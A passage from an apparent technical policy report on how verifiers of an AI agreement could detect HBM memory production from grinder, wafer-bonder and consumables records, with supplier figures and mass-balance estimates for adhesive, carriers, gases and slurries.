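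Those records are confidential. Disco said in advance of its 2025 briefing that it would not answer any question that might help predict a customer's manufacturing process, production capacity or investment plans. An AI agreement would have to give the verifier a legal right to the records, and customers might then stop sending revealing samples. A secret programme could also run its own trials, which would break some wafers and take a few months.

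A company may not need to own a grinder. Disco has a subsidiary that makes semiconductor and electronic parts under contract using Disco's machines, and other contractors offer wafer thinning. A state is unlikely to send secret HBM wafers to Japan, but it could use a domestic contractor, and inspectors would then find no grinder at its HBM plant.

### Rival suppliers

Tokyo Seimitsu, Disco's main Japanese rival, sells grinders and machines that test chips on the wafer. Quartr's *Tokyo Seimitsu (7729) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) reports record first-half orders of 80.6 billion yen for April to September 2025, with strong HBM-related demand for testing equipment. The total is therefore not evidence of a surge in orders for grinders used in HBM production.

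Chinese suppliers matter more to a verifier who relies on foreign sales records. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that several leading customers had already widely adopted equipment from U-Precision, the Chinese maker of thinning machines. Neither Disco's records nor Japanese customs data would include those machines. If the estimate of Disco's market share is right, its records could still cover most grinders worldwide but miss many of those in China, where outsiders know least about HBM production.

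### The American entry for thin-wafer equipment

Entry 3B991.b.1.k of the American export control list already covers equipment specially designed to process the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm and then separate them. This equipment is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters need a licence on those grounds for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China.

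The 100 µm limit includes equipment for HBM, flash memory and most low-voltage power devices. It excludes work on interposers that stay thicker than 100 µm, which slightly helps anyone looking for memory production. Image sensors are harder to classify because their silicon ends up far thinner than the limit, while the bonded pair of wafers in the machine stays thicker, and the entry doesn't specify which thickness counts.

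The words "specially designed" create the same difficulty as "designed for" in the entry on via etchers. A general-purpose grinder can thin a wafer to 500 µm or 50 µm, depending on the recipe, so its maker could reasonably argue that it was not specially designed for thin wafers, even if the buyer uses it for nothing else.

The light treatment is deliberate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its controls since 2022 are calibrated to affect advanced chip production without greatly disturbing commercial supply chains. A strict rule on grinders would affect nearly every chip company that buys American equipment. The bureau can still restrict sales to particular companies, including sales of some foreign-made goods, so whether a sale is restricted may depend more on the buyer than on the machine. Under this policy, most sales of thin-wafer equipment leave no licence application for a verifier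 to examine. The proposal in Congress concerns entry 3B001 and would not change this.

An AI agreement could use the 100 µm limit to decide which sales must be reported, without restricting them. The resulting list would be very long, and HBM plants would be a small minority of it. Limiting the list to tools that take 300 mm wafers and can handle wafers on removable carriers would remove most power-device and ordinary-memory lines. Suppliers could check both conditions from the order, although a buyer might add the carrier handling later.

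### Which features separate HBM from the rest

A grinder's model is most useful for ruling out HBM production. Disco's DFG8830 has four spindles and grinds hard, brittle materials on wafers of 100 to 150 mm, so it would suit silicon carbide power devices but cannot take a DRAM wafer. Taiko grinders are almost as easy to rule out. General 300 mm grinders, which have two grinding spindles and sometimes a third for polishing, can serve all four product groups in the comparison.

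A newer type of grinder may become a more informative sign of HBM production. Disco has developed grinders that also correct the wafer's shape and clean it chemically, because hybrid bonding requires exceptionally flat and clean surfaces. The company lists HBM and processors built from several small dies among the uses of hybrid bonding, some of which are still in development. As long as HBM makers continue to use solder bumps, such a grinder is more likely to be used for another product.

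The machines linked to the grinder provide stronger evidence. Flash-memory makers often connect it directly to a machine that moves the thinned wafer onto dicing tape, because a very thin wafer is easily damaged when carried. That arrangement leaves no opportunity to process the back of the wafer. A Taiko line needs a machine to cut off the rim, while an image-sensor line needs a permanent bonder. If wafers go from the grinder to a polisher and a reveal etcher and later to a debonder, the line is making HBM or something with very similar vias.

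Grinding recipes show some of this even when the other machines are in another building. An HBM wafer glued to a full-thickness carrier forms a pair about 1.6 mm thick, twice as thick as a bare wafer, so the operator has to set the grinder for that height. Image sensor wafers also arrive in pairs, but their recipe continues until only a few micrometres of silicon remain above the circuits, or stops slightly earlier and an etcher removes the rest.

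Buried vias can leave a more specific trace. The grinding wheel has to stop before it reaches them, so the plant needs to know how deep they are before grinding. Reed said that Amkor's process depends on knowing the variation in via depth at the start. A plant may therefore adjust the target thickness for each batch, or even each wafer, to match earlier measurements of its vias. A plant grinding flash memory or power devices has no reason to do that. But a fixed target would not rule out HBM, because a plant whose etcher makes vias of very consistent depth could use the same setting every time.

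Thickness logs are the most useful records a grinder produces. In Mumford and colleagues' process, the log would show 57 µm after grinding, 55 µm after polishing and 40 µm after the reveal etch. An interposer would stay much thicker. A power device might be ground and polished to the same thicknesses, but its manufacturer would have no reason to remove another 15 µm and then add an insulating film. The sequence would still fit stacked DRAM for servers.

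A plant could falsify the grinder's log, but it would also have to change the polisher's and etcher's records so that the thicknesses and wafer counts matched across all three. An inspector could test the records by measuring a few wafers between steps with an infrared gauge. The measurement takes seconds and reveals nothing about the circuit design, so a plant that makes sensors or power devices would have less reason to refuse it than to refuse a request for its masks.

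## Temporary bonding and debonding of thin wafers

An HBM maker needs temporary bonders to attach its wafers to carriers before grinding, and debonders to remove the carriers afterwards. These machines are better evidence of HBM production than grinders, because far fewer plants need them. But packaging companies, power-device makers and research centres own them too, and some newer ways of stacking memory would not need them.

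### Why a thin wafer needs a carrier

A plate's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a wafer ground from 775 to 50 µm becomes about 3,700 times easier to bend, and one ground to 30 µm about 17,000 times easier.

A thinner wafer is also lighter, so its sag under its own weight grows more slowly, with the inverse square of the thickness. A full-thickness 300 mm wafer held at its rim sags by just under 0.1 mm in the middle, and the same formula gives about 22 mm for a 50 µm wafer. The real sag would be smaller because a sheet bent that far also has to stretch, but the wafer would still be far too floppy for a robot arm to handle.

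The insulation and metal films on the front of the wafer also pull on the silicon and bow it, and the bow follows the same inverse-square rule. Films that bow a full-thickness wafer by a harmless 10 µm would bow a 50 µm wafer by about 2.4 mm, and in practice the wafer may curl up. A lithography machine can't focus on such a surface, and a polisher can't press on it evenly. Once the plant has glued the wafer to a carrier, most machines can handle the pair much like an ordinary wafer.

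### The bonding and release cycle

The cycle has seven steps:

1. **Coating.** A spin coater spreads liquid adhesive over one wafer, usually the carrier, and often a much thinner release layer over the other. The adhesive has to be thick enough to bury the solder bumps on the front of the memory wafer. A hot plate then drives off the solvent.
2. **Bonding.** The bonder presses the two wafers together in a vacuum, so that no air stays between them.
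3. **Curing.** Heat or ultraviolet light hardens the adhesive, if it needs hardening.
4. **Thinning and backside work.** The plant grinds the wafer, exposes the vias and adds insulation and metal pads.
5. **Mounting.** A machine sticks the finished back of the wafer to the tape of a film frame. This happens before the carrier comes off, so the thin wafer is never without support.
6. **Release.** The debonder separates the carrier from the wafer.
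7. **Cleaning.** Solvent removes the remaining adhesive from the front of the wafer and its bumps.

A bubble in the adhesive can ruin the wafer because nothing holds down the thin silicon above it. Thomas Rapps of SUSS MicroTec, a German maker of bonders, told Semiconductor Engineering that these voids and the wafer's tendency to warp can make the wafer separate from its carrier during grinding or heating, which leads to cracks.

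Cleaning is sometimes the slowest step. If the adhesive stays on the memory wafer, the plant often needs several cleaning modules to keep up with one debonder. If it stays on the carrier, the plant can clean the carrier later and elsewhere.

### How uneven adhesive becomes uneven silicon

The grinder levels the bonded pair as a whole, so wherever the adhesive is too thick, the silicon ends up thinner by the same amount. An extra 2 µm of adhesive hardly matters for a 775 µm wafer, but it is 7% of the thickness of a 30 µm die. Paul Lindner of EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonders, told Semiconductor Engineering that grinding usually cannot easily compensate for uneven adhesive.

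The best glass carriers contribute about 1 µm of the roughly 5 µm of variation that Amkor's Rick Reed described, and the adhesive contributes "a couple microns". A thinner adhesive layer would usually vary less, but it still has to cover the bumps. An early laser-release system from the American company 3M used 60 µm of adhesive with a variation of 1.5 µm, according to Chanchani's *Temporary Wafer Bonding / Debonding for 2.5D and 3D Technologies* (2012).

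When the adhesive thickness changes smoothly from centre to rim, each die is almost flat. A difference of 2 µm over 150 mm is less than 0.2 µm across an HBM4 die. But dies from different parts of the wafer differ in thickness. If all eleven thin dies in a 12-layer stack were 2 µm too thick, the stack would be 22 µm too tall, which is more than the height of one joint in the earlier calculation. Uneven adhesive can also leave some vias buried after the reveal etch.

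HBM makers therefore need more even adhesive layers than many other users. An order that limits variation in adhesive thickness to about 1 µm across a 300 mm wafer suggests buried vias or very thin dies, because a power device 100 µm thick would rarely justify the expense.

### Comparing the release methods

The table draws on figures from Semiconductor Engineering and Chanchani. Where it gives no number, the ranking is approximate.

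| Method | How the pair separates | Temperature the bond can take | Stress on the thin wafer | Speed | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal slide | Heat softens the adhesive and the machine slides the wafers apart | Softens above about 190 °C | High | Slow | Silicon or glass |
| Solvent | Liquid dissolves the adhesive, often through holes in the carrier | Depends on the adhesive | Low | Slow | Often perforated |
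| Mechanical peel | A blade opens a gap and the machine lifts the carrier off | Often about 250 °C | Moderate | Medium | Silicon or glass |
| Ultraviolet laser | Light breaks down the release layer | Up to 400 °C with polyimide adhesive | Very low | 20–30 wafers an hour | Glass |
| Infrared laser | Light breaks down the release layer | Above 900 °C with an inorganic layer | Very low | 20–30 wafers an hour | Silicon or glass |

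Thermal slide was the first of these methods to reach volume production for advanced packaging, according to EV Group. It suits HBM poorly because the plant has to deposit insulation and metal on the back of the wafer, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that the heat and stress of those steps can break wafers held by this type of adhesive. A debonder that works only by thermal slide is therefore evidence against commercial HBM production, though a secret programme might accept losing some wafers.

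HBM doesn't need the most heat-resistant bonds either. Chanchani notes that temperatures above 200 °C affect memory devices, and many adhesives can withstand 250 °C. Only a few can withstand 350 °C. An HBM maker has little reason to pay for those, but a power-device maker might, because the metal contacts on the back of its wafers may need strong heating.

The choice of carrier affects other machines in the plant. Glass lets ultraviolet light through, and manufacturers can tune it to expand at nearly the same rate as silicon. But a glass carrier costs almost twice as much as a silicon one of the same flatness, and it conducts heat badly. It also doesn't work with ordinary electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place by electric charge. A plant that uses glass carriers may therefore have to order etchers and deposition machines with different wafer holders, which could appear on a parts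 list. Amkor uses glass carriers when it exposes vias.

In 2012, laser release could not be used with silicon carriers because the lasers then in use could not pass through silicon. EV Group now sells the EVG880 LayerRelease, which uses an infrared laser to free layers from silicon carriers. Another recent method uses a flash of broad-spectrum light through glass. Semiconductor Engineering calls laser release the fastest method but also describes flash release as faster, so it is unclear which of the two is faster.

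Even a large HBM maker needs few debonders. At 25 wafers an hour and 85% availability, one laser debonder handles about 15,300 wafers a month. A company processing 100,000 wafers a month would need seven, compared with the 27 etching chambers estimated earlier. The small programme that needs 240 wafers with vias would occupy one debonder for about ten hours.

### The suppliers and their memory customers

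SUSS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates the company's share of the world market for temporary bonders and debonders at around 45%. The main competitors are EV Group, which has sold such equipment since 2001, and Tokyo Electron. *SUSS MicroTec Q3 2025 slides* (2025) names both as strong rivals. In South Korea, Zeus makes cleaning machines for HBM wafers. In China, KINGSEMI sells temporary bonders and debonders, and foreign suppliers' records don't include those sales, the same gap as for grinders.

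The most useful figure for a verifier would be the share of these machines that goes to HBM makers. SUSS calls thinning HBM wafers the most important submarket for temporary bonding and expects it to remain so for years, but "most important" could mean a third of sales or nearly all of them.

The company's order history suggests that the share is large. In August 2025, SUSS (2025) reported that many customers were ordering later than at the peak of the first AI waves, and ordering different products. Its bonding sales in 2025 were lower than in 2024, although its other packaging equipment sold well. In SUSS's *Conference Call FY 2025 Transcript* (2026), chief executive Burkhardt Frick attributed the weak bonding sales to a "digestion period" in which HBM makers absorbed the machines they already had.

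Demand then recovered sharply, with orders in SUSS's packaging-equipment segment rising from €54.3 million in the first quarter of 2025 to €99.7 million in the first quarter of 2026. SUSS's *Interim Statement as of March 31, 2026* (2026) names temporary bonders and debonders for leading HBM makers as the main driver. Bonding orders in that quarter were well above those for the whole first half of 2025. They follow the plans of three memory companies so closely that the product line probably depends heavily on those companies.

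Total orders are a much less informative measure of HBM expansion because they include many coating machines. SUSS (2026) announced a record order book of €601 million in November, but this covers all its products. In the first half of the year, coating machines made up more than half of the segment's equipment orders, largely because one Taiwanese packaging company ordered about €115 million worth, according to SUSS's *Half-yearly financial report 2026* (2026).

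The half-year report also gives a rough upper limit on bonding sales. Imaging machines brought in more than a quarter of the segment's €148.9 million in sales and coating machines about a third, so bonders of all kinds brought in at most about €62 million. Bonding sales were weak in that period, but the figure suggests a market small enough for a verifier to examine each order, which would be much harder for grinders.

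Frick also said in March that SUSS now supplied all three major memory makers, which must mean SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix had only just placed an order, for a research line developing HBM, and Frick said it was not a volume order. SK Hynix's production lines therefore probably rely mainly on other suppliers.

SUSS also reported that "the other Korean customer", evidently Samsung, still had a lot of underused equipment, so a verifier who estimated Samsung's HBM output from its bonder purchases would have overestimated it.

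Sales figures can understate current demand. SUSS's bonding sales fell sharply in the first half of 2026 because the company was still filling the weak orders of 2025, even though new bonding orders rose. HBM makers were expanding at the time, but sales alone would have suggested that they were cutting back.

The published figures contain little information about China. Chinese customers ordered €69.4 million of SUSS equipment in the first half of 2026, about a sixth of all orders, according to SUSS's *Conference Call H1 2026 Transcript* (2026). The company mentioned strong Chinese demand for machines that clean photomasks, the patterned plates used in lithography, so bonders may account for little of the total.

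Even if HBM makers bought a large share of temporary bonders, many of the plants that own one would not make HBM. Suppose that five HBM plants own 60 of the world's temporary bonders and thirty other plants own the remaining 40. Only one in seven plants with a bonder would then make HBM. An undeclared programme with one or two bonders would look much more like one of the thirty other plants than like an HBM plant.

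### Who else bonds wafers temporarily

Interposer makers are the hardest to tell apart from HBM makers. SUSS reports that some of its temporary bonding equipment goes into the leading packaging process for AI chip modules. Those packaging lines also use 300 mm wafers and may use the same carriers and adhesives. A bonder could move from one type of line to the other with little more than a new recipe.

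Makers of fan-out packages also use carriers. In these packages, the wiring spreads beyond the edges of the chip onto the surrounding moulding compound. Some makers build the wiring on a coated glass carrier first and attach the chips afterwards. They need a debonder to remove the finished package but no machine to join two wafers. Others work on large rectangular panels, which would not fit an HBM line. A plant with several laser debonders and no 300 mm wafer bonder is therefore more likely to make fan-out packages than HBM.

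Power and compound-semiconductor wafers are easier to exclude by size. SUSS supplies equipment for 200 mm silicon carbide wafers, and many compound-semiconductor wafers are smaller still. These wafers are brittle as well as thin, so their makers have good reason to use carriers. The exception is 300 mm silicon power wafers, such as Infineon's 20 µm ones, because a bonder for those could probably also take DRAM wafers.

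Chanchani reports that makers of MEMS, LED and radio-frequency chips used temporary bonding for years before HBM existed, mainly to hold wafers during thinning. MEMS makers also use carriers for wafers with fragile moving parts. Most of this work is on wafers of 200 mm or less. Once a verifier excludes machines for these smaller wafers, the main remaining users are HBM lines, stacked server memory, interposers, fan-out packages, some power devices and research centres.

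### Why image-sensor makers bond permanently

Image-sensor makers have several reasons not to separate their bonded wafers. The finished camera chip often needs the circuits on the second wafer, and the thinned sensor silicon would be extremely difficult to release and cut up on its own. An adhesive would also be far too uneven, since a variation of 2 µm would be nearly the thickness of the silicon.

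Sensor makers instead press two very smooth oxide surfaces together until they stick, then heat the pair to strengthen the bond. In newer sensors, copper pads on the two wafers join at the same time. The table compares the usual equipment for this process and for temporary bonding.

| | Temporary bonding | Permanent bonding of image sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Surface preparation on the order form | Spin coater, hot plates, sometimes an ultraviolet lamp | Plasma treatment and water cleaning |
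| Alignment on the order form | Tens of micrometres, because the carrier has no circuits | Often well below 1 µm if both wafers have circuits |
| Other machines ordered | Debonder, frame mounter, solvent cleaner | Annealing furnace, infrared alignment checker |
| Wafers entering the machine | One with circuits and one blank carrier | Usually two with circuits |
| What happens to the pair | The carrier comes off and returns for reuse | The two wafers stay together |

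The alignment specification is probably the most useful line on the order form, because a buyer who only wants to glue wafers to blank carriers has no reason to pay for sub-micrometre alignment. On the factory floor, an inspector could look for blank glass or silicon discs going back to the start of the line.

A "bonder" on an invoice could be temporary or permanent, because EV Group and SUSS sell both types. SUSS reports them as one product line. It left the permanent-bonding market in the 2010s and returned only a few years ago, so a SUSS bonder sold in between is probably a temporary one.

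A debonder is stronger evidence of AI-memory production than either type of bonder, because a normal image-sensor line never separates its bonded wafers. EV Group offers automated bonding and debonding systems as separate machines, so a buyer could order them months apart or from different suppliers. A verifier who searched only for bonders might miss the debonder.

### Methods without adhesive or carriers

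The infrared method could make temporary bonding harder to distinguish from permanent bonding. EV Group's version replaces the organic adhesive with a thin inorganic layer that survives the temperatures of ordinary chipmaking. A plant could join the carrier to the memory wafer with the same kind of bonder that an image-sensor maker uses, and would have no adhesive to buy or wash off. The infrared laser and the release layer would then be the main signs that the bond was temporary. EV Group (2026) presented the method at a trade show in South Korea, where it described its tools as critical to HBM, MEMS and sensors.

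Stacking whole wafers could remove the need for a carrier. The plant bonds a full-thickness memory wafer face down onto the stack, grinds it thin there, exposes its connections and adds the next wafer on top. The stack supports each new layer, as in the SAIMEMORY design described earlier. The plant would not need a temporary bonder, and its permanent bonders would resemble those of an image-sensor plant.

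This seriously reduces yield, because the plant can't discard bad dies before stacking them. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the positions of the bad ones are unrelated from wafer to wafer, only 43% of 8-layer stacks will contain only good dies. Spare circuits can make some of the other stacks usable. A memory company would be reluctant to accept such losses, but a government that needed a few thousand stacks might accept them.

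The major HBM makers are unlikely to abandon carriers soon. An abstract for a SUSS talk, ISES's *State-of-the art solutions for AI Chip manufacturing* (2025), predicts that stacking will move to hybrid bonding by HBM5 at the latest, but says that thinning the wafers will still require temporary bonding. This makes sense as long as makers cut the wafers into dies before stacking, because each wafer must be thin and finished on both sides before the cut. In May 2026, SUSS (2026) promoted both temporary bonding and whole-wafer hybrid bonding for future HBM. Two months earlier, Frick had described whole-wafer hybrid bonding for DRAM as experimental, with some customer interest but no firm business yet.

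Chanchani describes an older alternative, carriers that hold the wafer by electric charge instead of adhesive, but considers them impractical because they are expensive and require dangerously high voltages. A small secret programme could probably avoid a suspicious purchase most easily by borrowing time on a bonder and debonder at a domestic packaging company or research centre.

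## Consumables as evidence that machines are in use

A factory buys a machine once, but it buys consumables, the materials and parts that production uses up, for as long as the machine runs. Consumables can therefore help show whether a machine is in use now, which a record of the machine's purchase can't do. A secret programme that borrows a bonder and a debonder still needs adhesive, even though it leaves no purchase record for either machine.

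Counting Samsung's bonders, for example, overestimates its production because the machines were underused. Adhesive orders might have corrected the error, since Samsung had no reason to keep buying adhesive for idle machines.

To convert litres of adhesive into a number of wafers, the verifier has to know how much each wafer needs and what else the plant uses the adhesive for. Most consumables have so many other uses that the total amount used is almost worthless as evidence of HBM production, but a few are specific enough to be worth tracking.

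### Disco's sales of wheels and blades

Disco, which sells grinding wheels and dicing blades as well as the machines that use them, is the best public example of consumables sales tracking machine use. It records consumables sales when it ships the products, so these figures don't lag deliveries as its machine sales do.

Sales of machines and consumables can move in opposite directions. Between July and September 2025, machine shipments fell 25% from the previous quarter, while consumables rose 13% to a record, according to Disco's *FY2025 Second Quarter Financial Results* (2025). Disco attributed the fall to an unusually large number of deliveries in the previous quarter, and the rise to factors such as how intensively customers were running their machines. Some customers may have started using the newly delivered machines.

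Disco's *FY2022 Fourth Quarter Financial Results* (2023) reports that grinder shipments in early 2023 were 64% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of power-device makers, but consumables were down 13%. Disco attributed the drop to seasonality and a decline in customers' operating rates. A verifier who followed only grinder sales would have thought that the industry was thinning many more wafers, when it was probably thinning fewer.

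Both rose in the spring of 2024, according to Disco's *FY2024 First Quarter Financial Results* (2024). The table compares the changes in four quarters.

| Quarter | Grinders, on previous quarter | Grinders, on previous year | Consumables, on previous quarter | Consumables, on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | −3% | +64% | −16% | −13% |
| April–June 2024 | −1% | +37% | +7% | +45% |
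| July–September 2025 | −20% | +2% | +13% | +1% |
| October–December 2025 | +32% | +16% | +8% | +9% |

The record quarter of 2025 was only 1% above the same quarter of 2024, so the 13% rise was partly a recovery from a weak spring.

Exchange rates distort the figures too, because Disco reports values in yen and makes about 90% of its sales abroad. Disco (2026) reported another record for consumables between April and June 2026, and credited both busy customers and a weak yen. A dollar was worth 160.4 yen in that quarter, compared with 144.1 a year earlier. The same number of wheels sold at the same dollar price would therefore have brought in 11% more yen.

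Changes in definition can have a similar effect. In 2022 Disco moved some related tools into the consumables category. The 13% fall in early 2023 would have been 18% under the old definition.

Even Disco has trouble predicting consumables sales. In October 2025 it expected them to stay flat in the following quarter, but they rose 8%. Part of that rise may again have come from the exchange rate. Disco reported that consumables made up 22% of that quarter's shipments, or about 25 billion yen.

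The main weakness for a verifier is that Disco publishes only one total for consumables, although it breaks down its machine figures by customer type. In Disco's *Top Message* of June 2026, chief executive Kazuma Sekiya writes that consumables sold well, in line with customers' use of their machines, but the total does not show which customers were busiest. Disco can also stop publishing a breakdown. In 2024 it reported grinders for thin wafers separately from other grinders, but its 2025 results combine them.

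### The main supplies compared

Disco's internal records would show the customer and the type of wheel, but wheels are only one of the supplies an HBM line needs. The table gives examples of large suppliers, with rough storage lives for typical products. The last column is a judgement about 300 mm wafers.

| Supply | Examples of suppliers | Typical storage life | Link to vias and thin wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
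| Grinding wheels and dicing blades | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Years | Weak |
| Grinding and dicing tapes | Lintec, Mitsui Chemicals, Nitto | 6 months to 2 years | Weak |
| Temporary adhesives and release layers | Brewer Science, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Nissan Chemical | 6 to 12 months | Strong |
| Glass carriers | Corning, AGC, Schott | No practical limit | Fairly strong |
| Silicon carriers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | No practical limit | Weak |
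| Etch gases | Resonac, Kanto Denka, Linde | Years | Weak |
| Gases and liquids for insulating films | Merck, Air Liquide, Linde | Months to years | Weak |
| Copper additives for filling vias | MacDermid Enthone, Qnity, Shanghai Sinyang | About a year | Strong for vias |
| Polishing slurries | Entegris, Fujifilm, Resonac, Anji | 6 to 12 months | Weak |

Interposers and stacked server memory need the same adhesives and additives as HBM, so a strong link in this table does not imply a strong link to HBM.

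### Wheels, blades and tapes

The number of wafers that a grinding wheel can thin depends on its abrasive, the hardness of its bond and how much silicon it removes. If a fine wheel has 4 mm of usable abrasive and loses 1 µm on each wafer, it will last for 4,000 wafers. A plant that grinds 10,000 wafers a month would then use an average of 2.5 wheels a month, whether the wafers are for HBM, flash memory or cameras.

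Some wheels are more specific evidence, though usually against HBM production. Disco's *Development of Three Types of New Dicing Blades and New Dry Polishing Wheel* (2023) describes a new polishing wheel that deliberately leaves minute scratches on the back of the wafer to trap stray metal. An HBM maker would have little use for this wheel on its core dies, because the reveal etch would remove the scratches. Regular orders for it suggest that the plant makes ordinary memory or another product whose polished surface it leaves intact.

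Used wheels could also be evidence, because a wheel that cuts into a buried via picks up copper. Copper in a discarded wheel would give an inspector good reason to ask what the plant had ground, though it might come from interposers, since some interposer makers grind into copper deliberately. A clean wheel proves little, because a competent HBM maker stops grinding above the vias.

Blade use depends mainly on die size. Cutting a 300 mm wafer into HBM4 dies of 12.8 by 11 mm takes about 12 metres of cuts, while cutting it into power devices 2 mm square takes about 71 metres. A plant making small power devices may therefore wear out about six times as many blades per wafer as an HBM plant, and a plant that cuts with lasers may need no blades.

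Tape is slightly more useful evidence because grinding and dicing use different kinds. An ordinary memory wafer usually needs one piece of tape to protect its front during grinding and another to hold it during dicing. An HBM core wafer needs only the dicing tape, since the carrier replaces the grinding tape. A line that buys dicing tape but hardly any grinding tape probably thins its wafers on carriers, or bonds them permanently, as image-sensor makers do. At a company that makes both HBM and ordinary DRAM, the verifier would need separate figures for each line, because the grinding tape bought for the DRAM lines would hide this difference.

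### A balance for adhesive

Temporary adhesive is the most promising material to measure, because a plant uses it only to hold something it intends to release. Semiconductor Engineering's *Five Questions To Ask When Selecting A Temporary Bonding And Debonding System* describes a pair of materials from the American supplier Brewer Science. In one laser-release test, the layer on the device wafer was 2 µm thick and the layer on the carrier was 60 µm thick. The article lists HBM, processors, AI accelerators and programmable chips among the products that depend on temporary bonding.

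A mass balance compares the material a plant receives with the amount its declared output should need. For a plant that bonds 10,000 wafers a month with an adhesive layer 50 µm thick, the volume of adhesive left on each 300 mm wafer is

π × (15 cm)² × 0.005 cm ≈ 3.5 cubic centimetres.

The plant has to dispense more than that, because the spinning wafer throws off much of the liquid and some of the rest evaporates as solvent. If 30% of the dispensed volume stays on the wafer, each wafer needs about 11.8 cubic centimetres, and

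10,000 × 11.8 cm³ ≈ 118 litres a month.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. At 15% the plant would need 236 litres, and at 60% it would need 59. An outsider who knew only the size of the delivery could therefore be wrong about the number of wafers by a factor of two in either direction. An inspector inside the plant could make a much better estimate by weighing the adhesive bottle before and after a batch of 25 wafers.

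Purchases of the release material provide a second check. On the same assumptions, a 2 µm layer would need about 5 litres a month, but release materials often contain more solvent, so the real figure could be several times higher. If a plant's deliveries of the two liquids do not match the ratio in its recipes, it may be using one of them for something it has not declared, or it may have changed its recipe or thrown out an old batch.

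The solvent that washes off the adhesive is much harder to interpret. Brewer Science's *Thermal slide debonding for temporary bonding processes (Part 3 of 3)* recommends cleaning the wafer on a spinning table and notes that high-frequency sound waves can reduce the amount of solvent needed. The amount a plant uses therefore depends on its cleaning method as well as the number of wafers, and plants use similar solvents for other work.

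The adhesive market is more concentrated than the markets for gases and slurries, but no single company controls it. In 2013, Lau and colleagues listed adhesives from seven suppliers. At least three of them, 3M, Brewer Science and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, have also sold bonding equipment, so their records could link a customer's machines to its adhesive orders. Mergers have since changed the list, so a verifier would have to draw up a current one.

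### Counting carriers

Thomas Rapps of SUSS told Semiconductor Engineering that a plant can typically use a carrier up to ten times, because the chemicals in the process slowly attack it. A plant that bonds 10,000 wafers a month must therefore replace at least 1,000 carriers a month, or 2,000 if each carrier lasts only five uses.

A new line also needs a starting stock of carriers. If each wafer spends six days on its carrier, 2,000 carriers are in use at any time. A large first order followed by smaller regular ones would therefore fit a line that had started production. A first order with no follow-up might mean that the line had failed or was still in development.

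Glass carriers are much better evidence than silicon ones. Few other steps in a chip plant require blank 300 mm glass discs, although fan-out packaging lines and interposer makers also buy them. A silicon carrier may be just a blank wafer, which chip plants buy in large numbers for tests. An HBM maker that wanted to avoid attention could use silicon carriers, which are also cheaper, with a compatible release method.

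### Gases, copper and slurries

Etch gas might seem a good measure of via cutting. Etching eight million vias into a wafer, each 5 µm wide and 55 µm deep, removes about 0.02 grams of silicon. The reaction needs four fluorine atoms for each silicon atom, so in theory 0.07 grams of sulphur hexafluoride would be enough.

In practice the etcher uses far more than that. If it lets in 500 cubic centimetres of the gas a minute, measured at normal pressure, for five of the eight minutes that a via etch takes, it uses 16 grams a wafer, more than 200 times the theoretical minimum. The pumps remove nearly all of this gas before it can react with silicon. Gas purchases therefore indicate how long the etchers ran, but are a poor measure of how much silicon they removed.

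A microphone plant can easily use more sulphur hexafluoride. A 200 mm wafer with cavities 400 µm deep over 28% of its area loses about 8 grams of silicon, which would require 28 grams of the gas even if every fluorine atom reacted with silicon. Electricity companies also buy large quantities of it to insulate high-voltage switches. Some governments require factories to report emissions of the gas because it contributes strongly to global warming, but a plant's total would combine emissions from the via etchers and every other machine that uses it.

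The fluorocarbon that protects the via walls and the silicon compounds that form the insulating films have many other uses in chipmaking. A DRAM plant already buys them for hundreds of other steps, so the extra demand from HBM would be hard to find in its accounts.

Copper looks more promising, since the purpose of a via is to hold it. But a wafer with six million vias, each 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, holds surprisingly little:

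6,000,000 × π × (2.5 µm)² × 50 µm ≈ 0.006 cubic centimetres, or about 0.05 grams.

Plating also leaves copper on the surface, which the polisher later removes. A surface layer 2 µm thick contains

π × (15 cm)² × 0.0002 cm ≈ 0.14 cubic centimetres, or about 1.3 grams.

The surface layer therefore holds about 24 times as much copper as the vias. If the plant plated it 0.1 µm thicker, the extra copper would weigh more than the copper in all six million vias. Pads, bumps and ordinary wiring add more, so the weight of copper a plant buys is almost useless for estimating how many vias it fills.

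The plating additives are better evidence. Suppliers sell special mixtures for filling vias because fine wiring needs a different balance of ingredients. An order for a via mixture suggests that the plant is filling vias or preparing to do so. The quantity ordered is less reliable evidence, because additives break down in the bath even when no wafers go through it, and plants regularly replace part of the liquid. Orders from a busy line and a nearly idle one may therefore differ less than their output does.

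Slurry consumption depends on polishing time. A polisher uses roughly a quarter of a litre of slurry a minute, so eight minutes of via-related polishing across the two sides of a wafer would take two litres. A plant processing 10,000 such wafers a month would need 20,000 litres a month. But advanced processors need many more rounds of copper polishing than HBM vias do, so a large plant making them could use an extra 20,000 litres without an obvious change in its orders.

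### The supplies for a small programme

The next table applies the same assumptions to the small programme described earlier, which needs 240 wafers with vias for 8,000 HBM stacks. Each 100-metre roll of dicing tape is assumed to cover 250 wafers.

| Supply | 10,000 wafers a month | 240 wafers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary adhesive | 118 litres | 2.8 litres |
| Carriers, used ten times each | 1,000 | 24 |
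| Fine grinding wheels | 2.5 | 6% of one wheel |
| Dicing tape | 40 rolls | 1 roll |
| Sulphur hexafluoride for cutting vias | 163 kg | 4 kg |
| Polishing slurry for vias | 20,000 litres | 480 litres |

All of this except the gas and slurry would fit in the boot of a car. If only a quarter of the stacks worked, the programme would need four times as much, which is still only 11 litres of adhesive and 96 carriers.

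How much these amounts matter depends on what the plant has declared. If a plant reports no temporary bonding, even three litres of adhesive need an explanation. At a plant that uses 118 litres a month, three litres are only 2.5% of the total and could be explained by a few spoiled batches. The balance is therefore better at detecting a secret line in an unexpected place than a small diversion at a declared HBM plant.

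### Stockpiles, substitutes and shared sites

A state that expected inspections could buy supplies in advance. Adhesives are harder to stockpile because they typically expire within a year. But the expiry date marks the end of the supplier's guarantee, and the plant could test old adhesive on spare wafers before using it on memory wafers. It could also replace three litres of adhesive each year. Glass carriers and grinding wheels could be stored until the programme needed them.

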